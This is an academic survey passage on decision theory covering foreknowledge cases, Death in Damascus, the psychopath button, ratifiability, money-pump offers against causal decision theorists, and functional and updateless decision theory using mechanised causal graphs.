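Conditioning first gives her no such reason to smoke, but it leaves her less than certain of what the oracle told her. After the intervention to abstain, the baby is underweight only if it has the defect, so the probability that it is underweight falls from 1 to 0.27. If she had started with a credence of 0.9 that she would smoke, the probability would fall to 0.11, because smoking would be the likely explanation of the report. If she had started with a credence of 0.05, it would fall only to 0.69. The apparent effect of abstaining on the baby's weight therefore depends on how likely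 she thinks she is to abstain, although the defect is equally probable for both acts in every case.

Orthodox CDT conditions on the agent's evidence first and then sets the act. Hitchcock's theory sets the act first, on the grounds that an agent who makes a choice is intervening and should interpret her evidence accordingly. According to Stern, Hitchcock thinks that if she conditioned first, she would learn what was going to happen by default if she made no choice.

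### The oracle and the blackened lungs

Another of Stern's cases shows the appeal of Hitchcock's approach. An agent would enjoy smoking but would hate to get lung cancer. Smoking causes cancer, but only by blackening the lungs. An oracle tells her that a future medical test will show that her lungs have blackened. Stern thinks she should smoke, since she already knows that her lungs will blacken and may as well enjoy smoking.

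Versions of CDT differ on this case. Under Jordan Howard Sobel's version, she has a reason to abstain, because the chance of cancer would be higher if she smoked than if she didn't. As Stern reads Lewis, Lewis's version favours smoking, roughly because any effect of smoking on her lungs is already settled. Lewis's formula can be interpreted in more than one way. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, points out that the value of an act within a dependency hypothesis could be calculated from the chances alone or from everything the agent knows, including what an oracle has told her. In a 1982 letter to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, which Price quotes, Lewis wrote that it seemed "completely unclear" what conduct would be rational in such cases.

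Stern thinks causal theorists will struggle to give a principled justification for smoking. They hold that causal dependence is what matters, and smoking causes cancer whatever the agent knows. The verdict in favor of smoking is easy to explain on Hitchcock's theory. Conditioning on the agent's blackened lungs blocks the only path from smoking to cancer, so intervening to smoke is no evidence of cancer.

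The explanation fails if the story changes slightly. Suppose there is also a gene that blackens people's lungs and, by a separate route, makes them less susceptible to lung cancer. Blackened lungs are now an effect of both smoking and the gene. If the agent abstains and her lungs blacken anyway, she probably has the gene and its protection. Hitchcock's theory therefore gives her a reason to abstain that is unrelated to any harm from smoking.

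Nevin Climenhaga devised a simpler example, which Stern retells. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random and break down its door if necessary. Your crystal ball shows your door lying on the ground tomorrow morning. You could kick it down yourself, which would hurt your foot a little. The probability that the burglar picks your house is only 1 in 1,000 if you kick the door down, but much higher if you don't, because something else must then have broken it. According to Hitchcock's theory, you should kick it down, although doing so has no influence on which house the burglar picks. Stern thinks that according to CDT you clearly shouldn't, but he takes no stand on whether CDT is right.

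### Causation from the agent's point of view

Price thinks cases like these should change our view of causation. He starts from a parallel with chance. Suppose God offers you a free bet on the toss of a fair coin, paying $100 if you bet correctly on heads or $50 if you bet correctly on tails. Satan, who has a crystal ball, adds truthfully that when you bet on this coin, it lands tails about 99 percent of the time. A bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25 if you go by the chances, but they are worth $1 and $49.50 if you go by Satan's information. Lewis held that credences should normally follow known chances, but he made an exception for evidence like Satan's, so on his view you should bet on tails.

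Price argues that this conflicts with Lewis's decision theory if the agent can also decline to bet. Satan's information then concerns only what happens if she bets, whereas Lewis's formula requires unconditional credences. Price takes the unconditional credence in heads to be 0.5, which makes heads the better bet. But it would be odd if the option of refusing free money changed which bet was best.

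The argument is weaker than it looks, because the unconditional credence need not be 0.5. An agent who is nearly sure she will bet should have a credence in heads close to 0.01. Betting on heads has the higher causal expected utility only if her credence in heads exceeds one third, which requires her to be less than about 34 percent sure that she will accept the free bet. Price could reply that an agent has no such credences about her own acts while she is deliberating, but Lewis did not design his formula with that restriction.

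Price's proposal does not depend on this conflict. The philosopher Ned Hall treats chance as an expert on what to believe given one's evidence, so reasonable credences must match the chances. Price treats causation similarly. On his view, which he calls "EviCausalism", an outcome depends causally on an act if an expert deciding whether to perform the act would treat performing it as evidence about the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box then depend causally on the choice, and both CDT and EDT recommend taking one box. Anyone who dislikes this use of "cause" can keep the ordinary notion, but Price thinks they should then accept that CDT has exceptions, just as Lewis accepted exceptions to the rule that credences should match chances.

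Price denies that this implies a smoker could rid herself of a gene by giving up cigarettes. He uses the tickle defence to argue that smoking is no evidence of the gene from the agent's own point of view. To decide whether a correlation should matter to someone who is deliberating, he considers whether people who received the evidential policy at random would still do better. If they would, he sides with EDT. If not, he thinks the deliberator should ignore the correlation.

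In a randomised trial, people assigned to abstain would have the gene as often as anyone else. Neal's predictor relies on facts such as birthplace and height, so it could not predict a randomly assigned policy, and one-boxers would find the million no more often than two-boxers. If the predictor had a genuine crystal ball, however, its predictions would still be correlated with randomly assigned choices. Price therefore departs from ordinary CDT mainly in cases where the prediction is correlated with the choice however the choice is made.

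Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, reply that causal theorists can coherently keep their usual advice even then. They discuss a story by the philosopher Nikk Effingham in which his future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Since nobody can change the past, war seems likely. But Effingham's friends could hypnotise his present self into believing that a war had happened, poison him with polonium and send him back in time. Everything his future self reported would then be consistent with there being no war. Effingham thinks this plan would be rational. Bourne and Caddick Bourne hold that each side in such disputes has reasons that are good by its own standards but that the other side need not accept. In their view, either choice can make a person look absurd without being irrational.

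### Setting the evidence too

Stern wants to keep both the causal verdict in the burglar case and the verdict that the agent with the blackened lungs should smoke. He proposes that an agent with exotic evidence should condition on an intervention that brings the evidence about, rather than on the evidence itself. Formally, the agent sets both the act and the foretold result, cutting the arrows into each. A door broken by an intervention is no evidence about the burglar, and kicking it is pointless. Similarly, if an intervention blackens the lungs, neither smoking nor the gene explains their colour, so abstaining is no longer evidence of the gene.

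Applied to the underweight baby, the three procedures give the following probabilities.

| Procedure | Defect, if she abstains | Defect, if she smokes | Underweight, if she abstains | Underweight, if she smokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the act, then condition on the weight (Hitchcock) | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Condition on the weight, then set the act (orthodox CDT) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Set both the act and the weight (Stern) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

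Stern's procedure is consistent with the oracle's report and gives the woman no reason to smoke. Its drawback is that it leaves the probability of the defect at 0.1 (third row), as it was before the oracle spoke. Learning that the baby will be underweight should make her more worried about a defect, but she ignores this when she evaluates her options. She reasons as though the baby will be underweight because of something unconnected with either her choice or its genes.

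Stern agrees that she should not believe this. He draws on the philosopher Frank Ramsey's 1929 view that a deliberating agent treats her present decision as irrelevant to anything she regards as settled. We usually regard only past events as settled, and an intervention is independent of those. An agent who trusts an oracle also regards part of the future as settled. Stern thinks her choice is genuine only if it is also independent of that part, so she should consider only the possibilities in which it is independent.

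His later requirement that the options have equal chances is meant to support this idea. If smoking and abstaining each had a chance of 0.5 before the oracle spoke, the news that the baby will be underweight would raise the chance of smoking to 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91. The woman's choice would then not be genuine by that standard. Stern concludes that she has a genuine choice only if the low weight has a cause independent of what she decides.

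The procedure also needs a rule for imprecise forecasts. If the oracle says that the lungs will blacken, but not whether moderately or severely, several updated probability distributions are consistent with the graph. Stern suggests choosing the one closest to the original.

The procedure also has a more ordinary use. Suppose a test shows that a patient's lungs are already black, and she knows they will stay that way. A published statistical model has a variable for the future state of the lungs but none for their present state. If she conditions on black lungs in the model, abstaining will look like evidence of the protective gene. But her decision now cannot explain damage that is already there. Setting the variable to "black", rather than conditioning on it, reflects this. Stern thinks doctors and policy-makers often face the same problem when they apply a general model to a particular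 case.

### Foreknowledge without a new theory

Gallow thinks both amendments are unnecessary. The first argument concerns two Christmas presents, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal, but you don't know which is which. You have to put a decorative sticker on one present, and an oracle tells you that the one you choose will contain the toy. If you want the toy, Hitchcock's theory requires you to put the sticker on your own present, since the probability of getting the toy is then 1, compared with 0 if you put the sticker on your sister's. Under orthodox CDT the probability is 0.5 in both cases, so it makes no difference where you put the sticker.

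Gallow defends the orthodox verdict by imagining a bystander who can see inside the presents. If your sister had to pay $90 to put the sticker on her own present, the bystander would think she was wasting the money, whichever present held the toy, because the sticker changes only what she can expect to find. Gallow also uses this case against Glymour and Meek's claim that EDT and CDT differ only over whether choices are interventions. Even if the choice is an intervention, putting the sticker on your own present is better news than putting it on your sister's, so the theories differ over what makes an act worth choosing.

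CDT sometimes seems to give bad advice because of how it evaluates counterfactuals. Suppose a bet on heads costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, but an oracle has said that the coin will land tails. If CDT uses only the coin's chances, the bet is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25, and CDT recommends a bet the agent knows she will lose. Gallow replies that because betting has no influence on the coin, we should hold fixed how the coin actually lands, as well as its chances, when we ask what would happen if she bet. The bet is then worth −$50.

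Survival in battle is different, because it can depend on the choice. In one example, a pauper has a 10 percent chance of surviving tomorrow's battle without armour and a 90 percent chance with it, but armour would cost his life savings. An oracle tells him that he will survive. Gallow assumes that if he performs an act, what would result from it is whatever actually results, an idea related to the "centred chances" that Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from long ago*, defends. Let survival be worth 10, the savings 1, and c be the pauper's credence that he will buy the armour. Then

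U(buy) = c × 10 + (1 − c) × (0.9 × 10) = 9 + c

U(do not buy) = c × (0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1) + (1 − c) × 11 = 11 − 9c

CDT favours buying the armour if c is above 0.2 and not buying it if c is below 0.2. If he buys the armour, it probably saves his life, but if he goes without it and survives, buying it would have wasted money. Gallow considers it a defect that CDT's advice depends on what the agent expects to do, but notes that this also happens in cases with an ordinary predictor and no foreknowledge.

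In the example of the blackened lungs, Gallow adds that the agent is very confident that only smoking blackens lungs. If she follows Stern's advice, she smokes, her lungs blacken as the oracle said, and she probably gets cancer that she would have avoided by abstaining. She knew that her lungs would blacken, but not that they would blacken whatever she did. Someone who knows he will oversleep and miss a meeting likewise cannot use that knowledge to justify staying in bed. If the agent abstains, she should come to doubt the oracle, or her memory of what it told her.

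Gallow's last example is harder for Stern. You can have either $1 or $100, and an oracle tells you that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. Stern's procedure sets that result from outside the model, so it holds whichever sum you take, and the procedure permits you to take the $1. Stern replies that if you are certain the forecast is true only because of what you are about to choose, you are not making a genuine choice, and the norms of rational choice do not apply. This reply implies that it does not matter what you do, which is hard to accept when taking the larger sum would leave you $99 better off.

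## When the choice is evidence about which act is better

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent values two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever she believes about the prediction, so she can ignore the evidence her choice provides about it. In other problems no act dominates, so the agent's credences affect which act has the higher causal expected utility, and her own decision may shift those credences.

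### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper, who published the counterfactual version of CDT in 1978, illustrated the difficulty with an old story. Death meets a man in Damascus and says he will come for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt, 2019) quotes the decision problem that Gibbard and Harper based on this story. In it, the man knows that Death fills in an appointment book weeks ahead, using highly reliable predictions. The man will die if and only if the book names the city where he will be.

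Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the trip to Aleppo cost 1. If a is the man's credence that Death will be waiting in Aleppo, then

U(Aleppo) = (1 − a) × 10 − 1 = 9 − 10a

U(Damascus) = a × 10 = 10a

The two are equal when a is 0.45. Below that figure CDT favours going to Aleppo, and above it CDT favours staying in Damascus.

But a depends on what the man expects himself to do. Suppose Death predicts correctly 90 percent of the time, whichever city the man chooses, and let c be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. Then a = 0.9 × c + 0.1 × (1 − c).

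| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | Credence that Death is in Aleppo | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.4375 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 9 |

Whichever city he leans towards, the other looks safer, and once he settles on one, he will wish he had chosen the other. EDT recommends staying whichever way he leans. He has a 10 percent chance of surviving in either city, so staying is worth 1 and going is worth 0, and he should avoid the journey.

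### The psychopath button

Death in Damascus leaves most people unsure what the man should do. In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published cases in which CDT appears to recommend an act that seems clearly wrong. In the best-known case, Paul can press a button that will kill every psychopath. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live in a world with them than die. He is fairly sure that he isn't a psychopath, and confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

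Let pressing be worth +1 if Paul is not a psychopath and −10 if he is, and let refraining be worth 0. Suppose his credence that he is a psychopath would be 0.95 if he learned that he was going to press and 0.01 if he learned that he wasn't. He thinks it unlikely that he will press, so his present credence is 0.05. Then

U(press) = 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45

CDT therefore favours pressing. But conditional on pressing, the value is 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 10 = −9.45, because if he presses, he almost certainly kills himself. Egan and the people he consulted thought pressing was plainly irrational. His explanation was that when you have two options, it is irrational to choose the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome.

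Some philosophers think Egan's cases should not move anyone who accepts two-boxing. A two-boxer has already accepted that an act can be terrible news and still be the right choice. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that if Newcomb's problem does not already refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also defends CDT by appealing to what causal theorists are already committed to in Newcomb problems.

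The parallel is incomplete, because a two-boxer who becomes certain that she will take both boxes still values two-boxing more highly, whereas if Paul becomes certain that he will press, his causal expected utility for pressing falls to −9.45 and CDT recommends against it. Cantwell (2010) argues in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* that the case is not a counterexample, since Egan judges the act under a description of Paul's situation that is inconsistent with the one CDT used. But he grants that CDT can recommend an act that looks worse than its alternative as soon as the agent has decided on it.

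### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey had already proposed a test that excludes such acts. A choice is ratifiable if it would still be the best option once the agent had finally decided on it. He introduced the test to bring EDT's advice into line with CDT's, but causal theorists also use it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a precise definition. Write U(B | A) for the causal expected utility that act B would have if the agent learned that she was going to perform A:

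U(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(B, K)

Act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as great as U(B | A) for every alternative B. As Skyrms points out, U(A | A) is the evidential value V(A). The test differs from EDT because it also values the alternatives using the credences the agent would have on choosing A.

The table applies it to three familiar problems and to Skyrms's "Nice Demon". In Nice Demon, a demon that the agent believes to be infallible has predicted which of two acts she will choose. She gets 1 for the first act and 2 for the second if the prediction is correct, and nothing otherwise.

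| Problem | Act | Value of the act, if she is sure she will do it | Value of the other act, by the same credences | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, 90% accuracy | One box | 900,000 | 901,000 | No |
| | Both boxes | 101,000 | 100,000 | Yes |
| Death in Damascus | Stay | 1 | 8 | No |
| | Go to Aleppo | 0 | 9 | No |
| Psychopath button | Press | −9.45 | 0 | No |
| | Refrain | 0 | 0.89 | No |
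| Nice Demon | First act | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| | Second act | 2 | 0 | Yes |

Ratifiability gives the same answer as causal decision theory in Newcomb's problem and rules out pressing the button. It also rules out refraining, because a man who is sure he will refrain is nearly sure that he is not a psychopath and could safely press. In the Nice Demon problem it allows both acts, although one pays twice as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that ratification is a way to analyse the instability but does not fully resolve it, since a rational agent still needs to know what to do when no option, or more than one, is ratifiable.

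Choosing at random is sometimes ratifiable when no other option is. If the trip costs nothing and Death cannot predict a coin toss, a man who decides to toss a coin has no reason to think either city safer, so tossing is ratifiable. But a version of the story by the philosopher Paul Weirich rules this out, because Death would know that the man had randomised and would hunt him down wherever he was.

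Gallow and David Barnett proposed measuring an act's degree of ratifiability instead of only classing it as ratifiable or not. With two options, this degree is the act's value in the third column of the table minus the other act's value in the fourth, and the agent should choose the act with the higher degree. Refraining scores −0.89 and pressing −9.45, which agrees with Egan's intuition. Staying in Damascus scores higher than going to Aleppo (−7 against −9), and two-boxing still scores higher than one-boxing.

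According to the encyclopedia, Spencer objects that the proposal can forbid an act the agent is going to perform, even when that act has the best prospects given that she will perform it. In the Nice Demon problem, for example, an agent who is certain that she will choose the first act expects 1 from it and 0 from the second, yet the second has the higher degree of ratifiability. Gallow himself argues that any theory that removes instability must give up the sure-thing principle, a form of dominance reasoning. That is a serious problem for two-boxers, because their original argument was based on dominance.

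### Deliberating until credences settle

Another reply keeps CDT's formula and examines how the agent's credences change as she deliberates. Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process that "seeks the good". The agent becomes more confident that she will perform an act whenever it looks better than what she currently expects from the problem as a whole. She then revises her other credences to match and re-evaluates her options. In Death in Damascus, plausible versions of this process lead to the middle row of the first table. There the man is 44 percent sure that he will go to Aleppo and both cities are worth 4.5, so he has no further reason to change his mind.

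The same process would leave Paul about 9 percent confident that he will press. His credence that he is a psychopath would be one in eleven, and at that credence pressing and refraining are both worth 0. So Schwarz denies that, under CDT, a rational agent should decide to press. The agent should become undecided, and unsure whether she is a psychopath.

The philosophers Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce both hold that CDT's real verdict is the one it gives at this point of balance, or equilibrium. Arntzenius argues that an ideally rational person would never have had the wrong credences, so she must always be in equilibrium, and modelling deliberation is only a way to find out where equilibrium lies. He treats her credences about her acts as a mixed act, so Paul would in effect press with a probability of 0.09. Joyce argues that an agent should use any relevant information she can get without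 giving anything up before she decides, and each step of deliberation provides some. On his view, once her options are tied, she may pick either. Arntzenius also counts foreseeable regret as a reason against an act, while Joyce does not.

Armendt thinks CDT needs neither requirement and correctly values an agent's options at every moment by her credences at that moment. He replies to another of Egan's cases, in which Mary considers shooting her rival but knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim. CDT recommends shooting while Mary thinks she lacks the lesion. Her leaning towards shooting is evidence that she has it, and once she takes this into account, CDT recommends refraining. According to Armendt, Egan applied the first recommendation to Mary after her credences had changed, and stopped her deliberation at an arbitrary point, since one more step would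 make shooting look better again.

He also has practical objections to requiring equilibrium. Deliberation takes time, and the delay may leave the agent worse off. In a lopsided problem, the equilibrium credences can also be very hard to work out. Someone who recognises an unstable problem can "just pick", since the options would be tied at the end of deliberation anyway.

This advice is hard to accept in the button case, because a tie permits Paul to press, and if he does, he will almost certainly die. Ahmed and the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood object that deliberation ought to settle on an option, not on a probability for each. Ahmed also rejects Egan's diagnosis, because in some other problems it makes every option irrational. In Death in Damascus, for example, whichever city the man chooses, he can confidently expect it to be the worse one.

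The result can also depend on where deliberation starts. In the Nice Demon problem, an agent who begins 90 percent sure that she will choose the first act values it at 0.9 and the second at 0.2. She becomes surer of the first and ends up with 1. An agent who began less than two-thirds sure of the first act would end up with 2. Schwarz considers whether every equilibrium is rationally acceptable, only those the agent could reach by deliberating, or only the best. He prefers the last answer, which would presumably favour the second act here.

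Even a unique equilibrium can give the agent a strangely optimistic view of her prospects. The man in Damascus values each city at 4.5, as though he had about an even chance of surviving, but he knows that Death finds nine people in ten. *Dicing with death* describes a 2014 problem of Ahmed's in which the man can pay a small fee to let an unpredictable coin choose the city. The toss would raise his chance of survival from 0.1 to 0.5. With the figures used here, it is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 before the fee, so under EDT he should pay up to 3.5 for it. Under CDT he should pay nothing, because the values of the two cities always add up to 9, so at least one of them is worth 4.5 or more without a fee.

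### Selling boxes to a causal agent

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) shows how someone could profit from this gap between what a CDT agent estimates and what happens to it. In their "Adversarial Offer", a buyer may purchase one of two boxes for $1, or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her predictions are 75 percent accurate, and the buyer has no way to randomise that she can't predict.

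Let p0, p1 and p2 be the buyer's credences that she predicted he would buy nothing, the first box and the second box. They add up to 1. The first box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, and likewise for the second, so

P(money in first box) + P(money in second box) = (p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0

The sum is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 0.5 or more of containing money. The causal expected utility of buying that box is at least

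0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

CDT therefore tells him to buy. But whichever box he buys contains money only 25 percent of the time, so the seller's expected profit is

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

As soon as he has paid, the buyer expects to lose $0.25. Under EDT he should decline, because buying either box is worth −$0.25. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem still leaves with $1,000, whereas the buyer expects to lose money he could have kept by declining.

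Settling his credences first doesn't help. If he is certain that he will buy one box and equally inclined to buy either, buying each is worth $0.50 and declining is worth nothing, so he is in equilibrium and still buys a box.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the expected loss into a certain one. On Monday, after the prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will follow CDT on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so under CDT he should pay. He is then certain to lose $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

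The seller needs very little predictive accuracy, which weakens the objection that nobody can predict causal theorists well enough. A seller who is right 55 percent of the time could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would still expect at least one box to be worth at least $0.05 more than its price, and the seller would make about $0.05 per sale. Most people are at least that predictable in games such as rock-paper-scissors, and a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. Tossing a coin would protect the buyer in the original problem, but CDT never gives him a strict preference for tossing it over buying the better box. If the seller would see the toss and empty the boxes, CDT gives the buyer a reason not to toss.

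Causal theorists could also accept the loss. The encyclopedia defends a common view that the rationality of a choice should be judged at the time the agent makes it, so a sequence is rational if every choice in it is. Causal theorists already accept that an agent should pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the prediction, and should take both boxes afterwards if she has made no commitment. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in that case the agent loses her influence over the prediction once it is made, and that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. Their reply can be disputed, since on Tuesday the buyer gains direct control over the purchase. But a defence of sequences does not apply to the original offer, in which the buyer makes only one choice and loses money on average.

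Requiring a ratifiable choice does not help him either, because he has none. If he were sure he would buy one box, the other would look better, and if he were sure he would decline, both would look worth buying. A more promising amendment gives the buyer several probability distributions instead of one and has him judge each act by the distribution that is worst for it. If one distribution gives the first box a 25 percent chance of containing money and another gives the second box the same chance, each purchase is worth −$0.25 at worst, so he declines. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is worth $1,000 more on every distribution. The drawback is that he may turn down both of two complementary bets, even though an agent with a single distribution would always accept at least one of them.

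In *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon tries a related approach, using risk aversion to answer several of the alleged counterexamples. He still thinks the right causalist response to pure instability is an open problem.

### One set of credences for every act

CDT can take account of the evidence that deliberation produces. If the man in Damascus notices that he is leaning towards Aleppo, he may become more confident that Death is there and recalculate the value of going to each city. The formula requires unconditional credences in the dependency hypotheses, but these can be the credences he has after noticing which way he leans. Armendt is right that advice can change with the evidence without being inconsistent, and to this extent Egan is wrong that CDT ignores what a choice reveals.

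CDT cannot value each act by the credences the agent would have on choosing that act. That would mean comparing U(A | A) for every A, which is the evidential rule and would recommend one box in Newcomb's problem. The buyer in the Adversarial Offer therefore cannot decline on the grounds that whichever box he buys will probably be empty. On Monday he may treat his own purchase as a future event like any other, and CDT lets him pay $0.20 to prevent it. On Tuesday CDT recommends buying, even though he could decline for free.

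## Setting an act, a policy or a shared procedure

The interventions discussed so far have all set a single act. But an act comes from a rule the agent follows, and a good predictor may respond to the rule. So what would happen "if I chose x" depends on whether we set the act or the rule behind it.

### Adding the decision rule to the graph

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add a second layer to the causal graph. Each ordinary variable gets one extra parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable's probabilities depend on its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. A policy consists of the rules for all the agent's decisions, so in a problem with one decision the rule and the policy are the same thing. In Newcomb's problem, two routes lead from the rule to the payoff:

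decision rule → choice → payoff

decision rule → predictor's mechanism → prediction → payoff

The rule takes the place of the "disposition" in the earlier graph. Write E[U | ...] for the expected utility given whatever follows the bar. Three decision theories then ask for three different quantities:

EDT: E[U | choice, observations]

CDT: E[U | do(choice), observations]

FDT: E[U | do(rule)]

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to the other two theories. Under FDT, an agent should choose the output it would want from every instance of its own decision procedure.

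In Newcomb's problem, the first two queries give the usual evidential and causal verdicts. When the agent sets the rule, it still affects both the choice and the prediction, so the two change together. Each option then has the same value as under EDT, but the difference between the two values is now an effect of what the agent sets.

In the smoking lesion, setting the rule leads to the same choice as setting the act. The lesion causes cancer whatever rule the agent follows, so an FDT agent smokes. FDT therefore gives anyone who wants to take one box and also to smoke a reason to treat Newcomb's problem differently from the smoking lesion, because the prediction depends on how the agent decides but the cancer does not. Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction with a point that causal theorists accept. A CDT agent would welcome a binding commitment to one-box if it took effect before the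 prediction, but would refuse one to abstain from smoking, because abstaining would not lower its risk.

### Seeing the money first

In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing. In Transparent Newcomb, a variant due to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see what they contain before choosing. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if it expects that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw that the second box was full. Suppose the agent sees a full box.

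An EDT agent takes both boxes once it knows what they contain, so EDT now agrees with CDT. In the graph, observing the prediction blocks the path from the choice back through the rule.

FDT compares rules from a standpoint before the agent looks. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate about what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the four possible rules have these values:

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Expected winnings |
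|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | Take the $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Leave the $1,000 | Leave the $1,000 | $900,000 |
| Take both boxes | Take the $1,000 | $101,000 |
| Take both boxes | Leave the $1,000 | $100,100 |

The first rule is best, so an FDT agent that sees a full box still leaves the $1,000. Causal and evidential theorists find this very odd, and it becomes odder as the sum in the first box grows. By the same calculation, the agent should leave anything up to about $888,000, even though it can see both sums and could take both.

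Yudkowsky and Soares answer with Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver who detects lies with 99 percent accuracy will rescue it only if it will pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Once there, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent would see any reason to pay, so neither can honestly promise to beforehand, and the driver leaves them both behind. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the problem has the same structure as Transparent Newcomb, yet many people think the rescued agent should pay and the agent who sees a full box should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this inconsistency to framing, though they acknowledge that the hitchhiker story has moral overtones. These overtones may explain more of the difference than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, since most people think they should repay a rescuer whether or not she could predict what they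 would do.

Some versions of Transparent Newcomb are not well defined. If the predictor forecasts the choice, an agent that one-boxes only when the second box is empty will falsify every forecast, while one that one-boxes only when that box is full will make every forecast come true. Neal calls such scenarios "not entirely coherent" for this reason. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the difficulty by having the predictor forecast how the agent's rule responds to a full box. The prediction then depends on the rule, and the choice depends on the rule and the prediction, so the graph has no cycle.

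### Playing against a twin

Setting a rule instead of an act isn't enough in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, where two agents with identical source code choose, in separate rooms, whether to cooperate or defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other receives nothing.

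These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation in place of the full box. Lewis had argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same. In *Prisoners Dilemma*, he drops the requirement that anyone makes a prediction. It is enough that the agent gets the million only if some process that could be used to predict her choice has the right result. The best such process is to put a replica of her in a replica of her situation and see what it does, and a twin in the next room is such a replica.

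An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation is evidence that her twin cooperates too, while a CDT agent defects because defecting earns her $1,000 more whatever her twin does.

What happens if we set the rule depends on what setting it means. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a causal model has to specify, for every variable, how one would measure it and how one would intervene on it. Both twins' rules result from compiling the same source code. One could change the result in one machine only:

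this agent's rule ← source code → twin's rule

The intervention then cuts the arrow from the source code to this agent's rule but keeps the arrow to the twin's rule, so defecting is still worth $1,000 more. Alternatively, we could suppose that this source code compiles differently wherever anyone compiles it. This second reading adds an arrow from the agent's rule to the twin's, so the twins must either both cooperate or both defect. Cooperating is then worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues call the first kind of dependence physical and the second logical.

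A physical intervention can also affect both twins if it comes early enough. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a CDT agent that knows it will soon be copied and then play against its copy. Under CDT, the agent should rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying, because the copy will inherit the change. If it misses that chance, it should not rewrite itself after the copying, because the change would then affect only one of them. The agent has the same preferences and expects to play the same game at both times.

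### Six theories

FDT differs from CDT in two ways, which the original presentation did not separate. An FDT agent is "updateless", meaning that it evaluates whole rules without first updating on what it has observed, and it also counts logical effects. An agent can adopt either feature without the other, and can also be updateless while conditioning instead of intervening, so MacDermott and colleagues arrive at six theories.

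| Theory | What the agent evaluates | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Conditions on the act and its observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Sets the act physically, given its observations | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Sets the act logically, given its observations | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
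| Updateless EDT | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Sets the rule physically | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | Sets the rule logically | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In Transparent Newcomb, the three updateless theories recommend taking one box and the other three recommend taking both, whether or not they consider logical effects. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, being updateless makes no difference because the agent observes nothing about the twin's choice. The two theories that consider only physical effects recommend defecting, and the other four recommend cooperating. In the original Newcomb problem, a theory can depart from CDT either by being updateless or by considering more than physical effects, and either change is enough for it to recommend one-boxing.

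Surprisingly, updateless CDT one-boxes without any appeal to logic, because the rule comes before the prediction and physically affects it. A two-boxer will reply that the query places the agent's choice earlier than it really is. By the time of the choice, the predictor has already examined the agent, so nothing the agent can still do will change what the predictor found.

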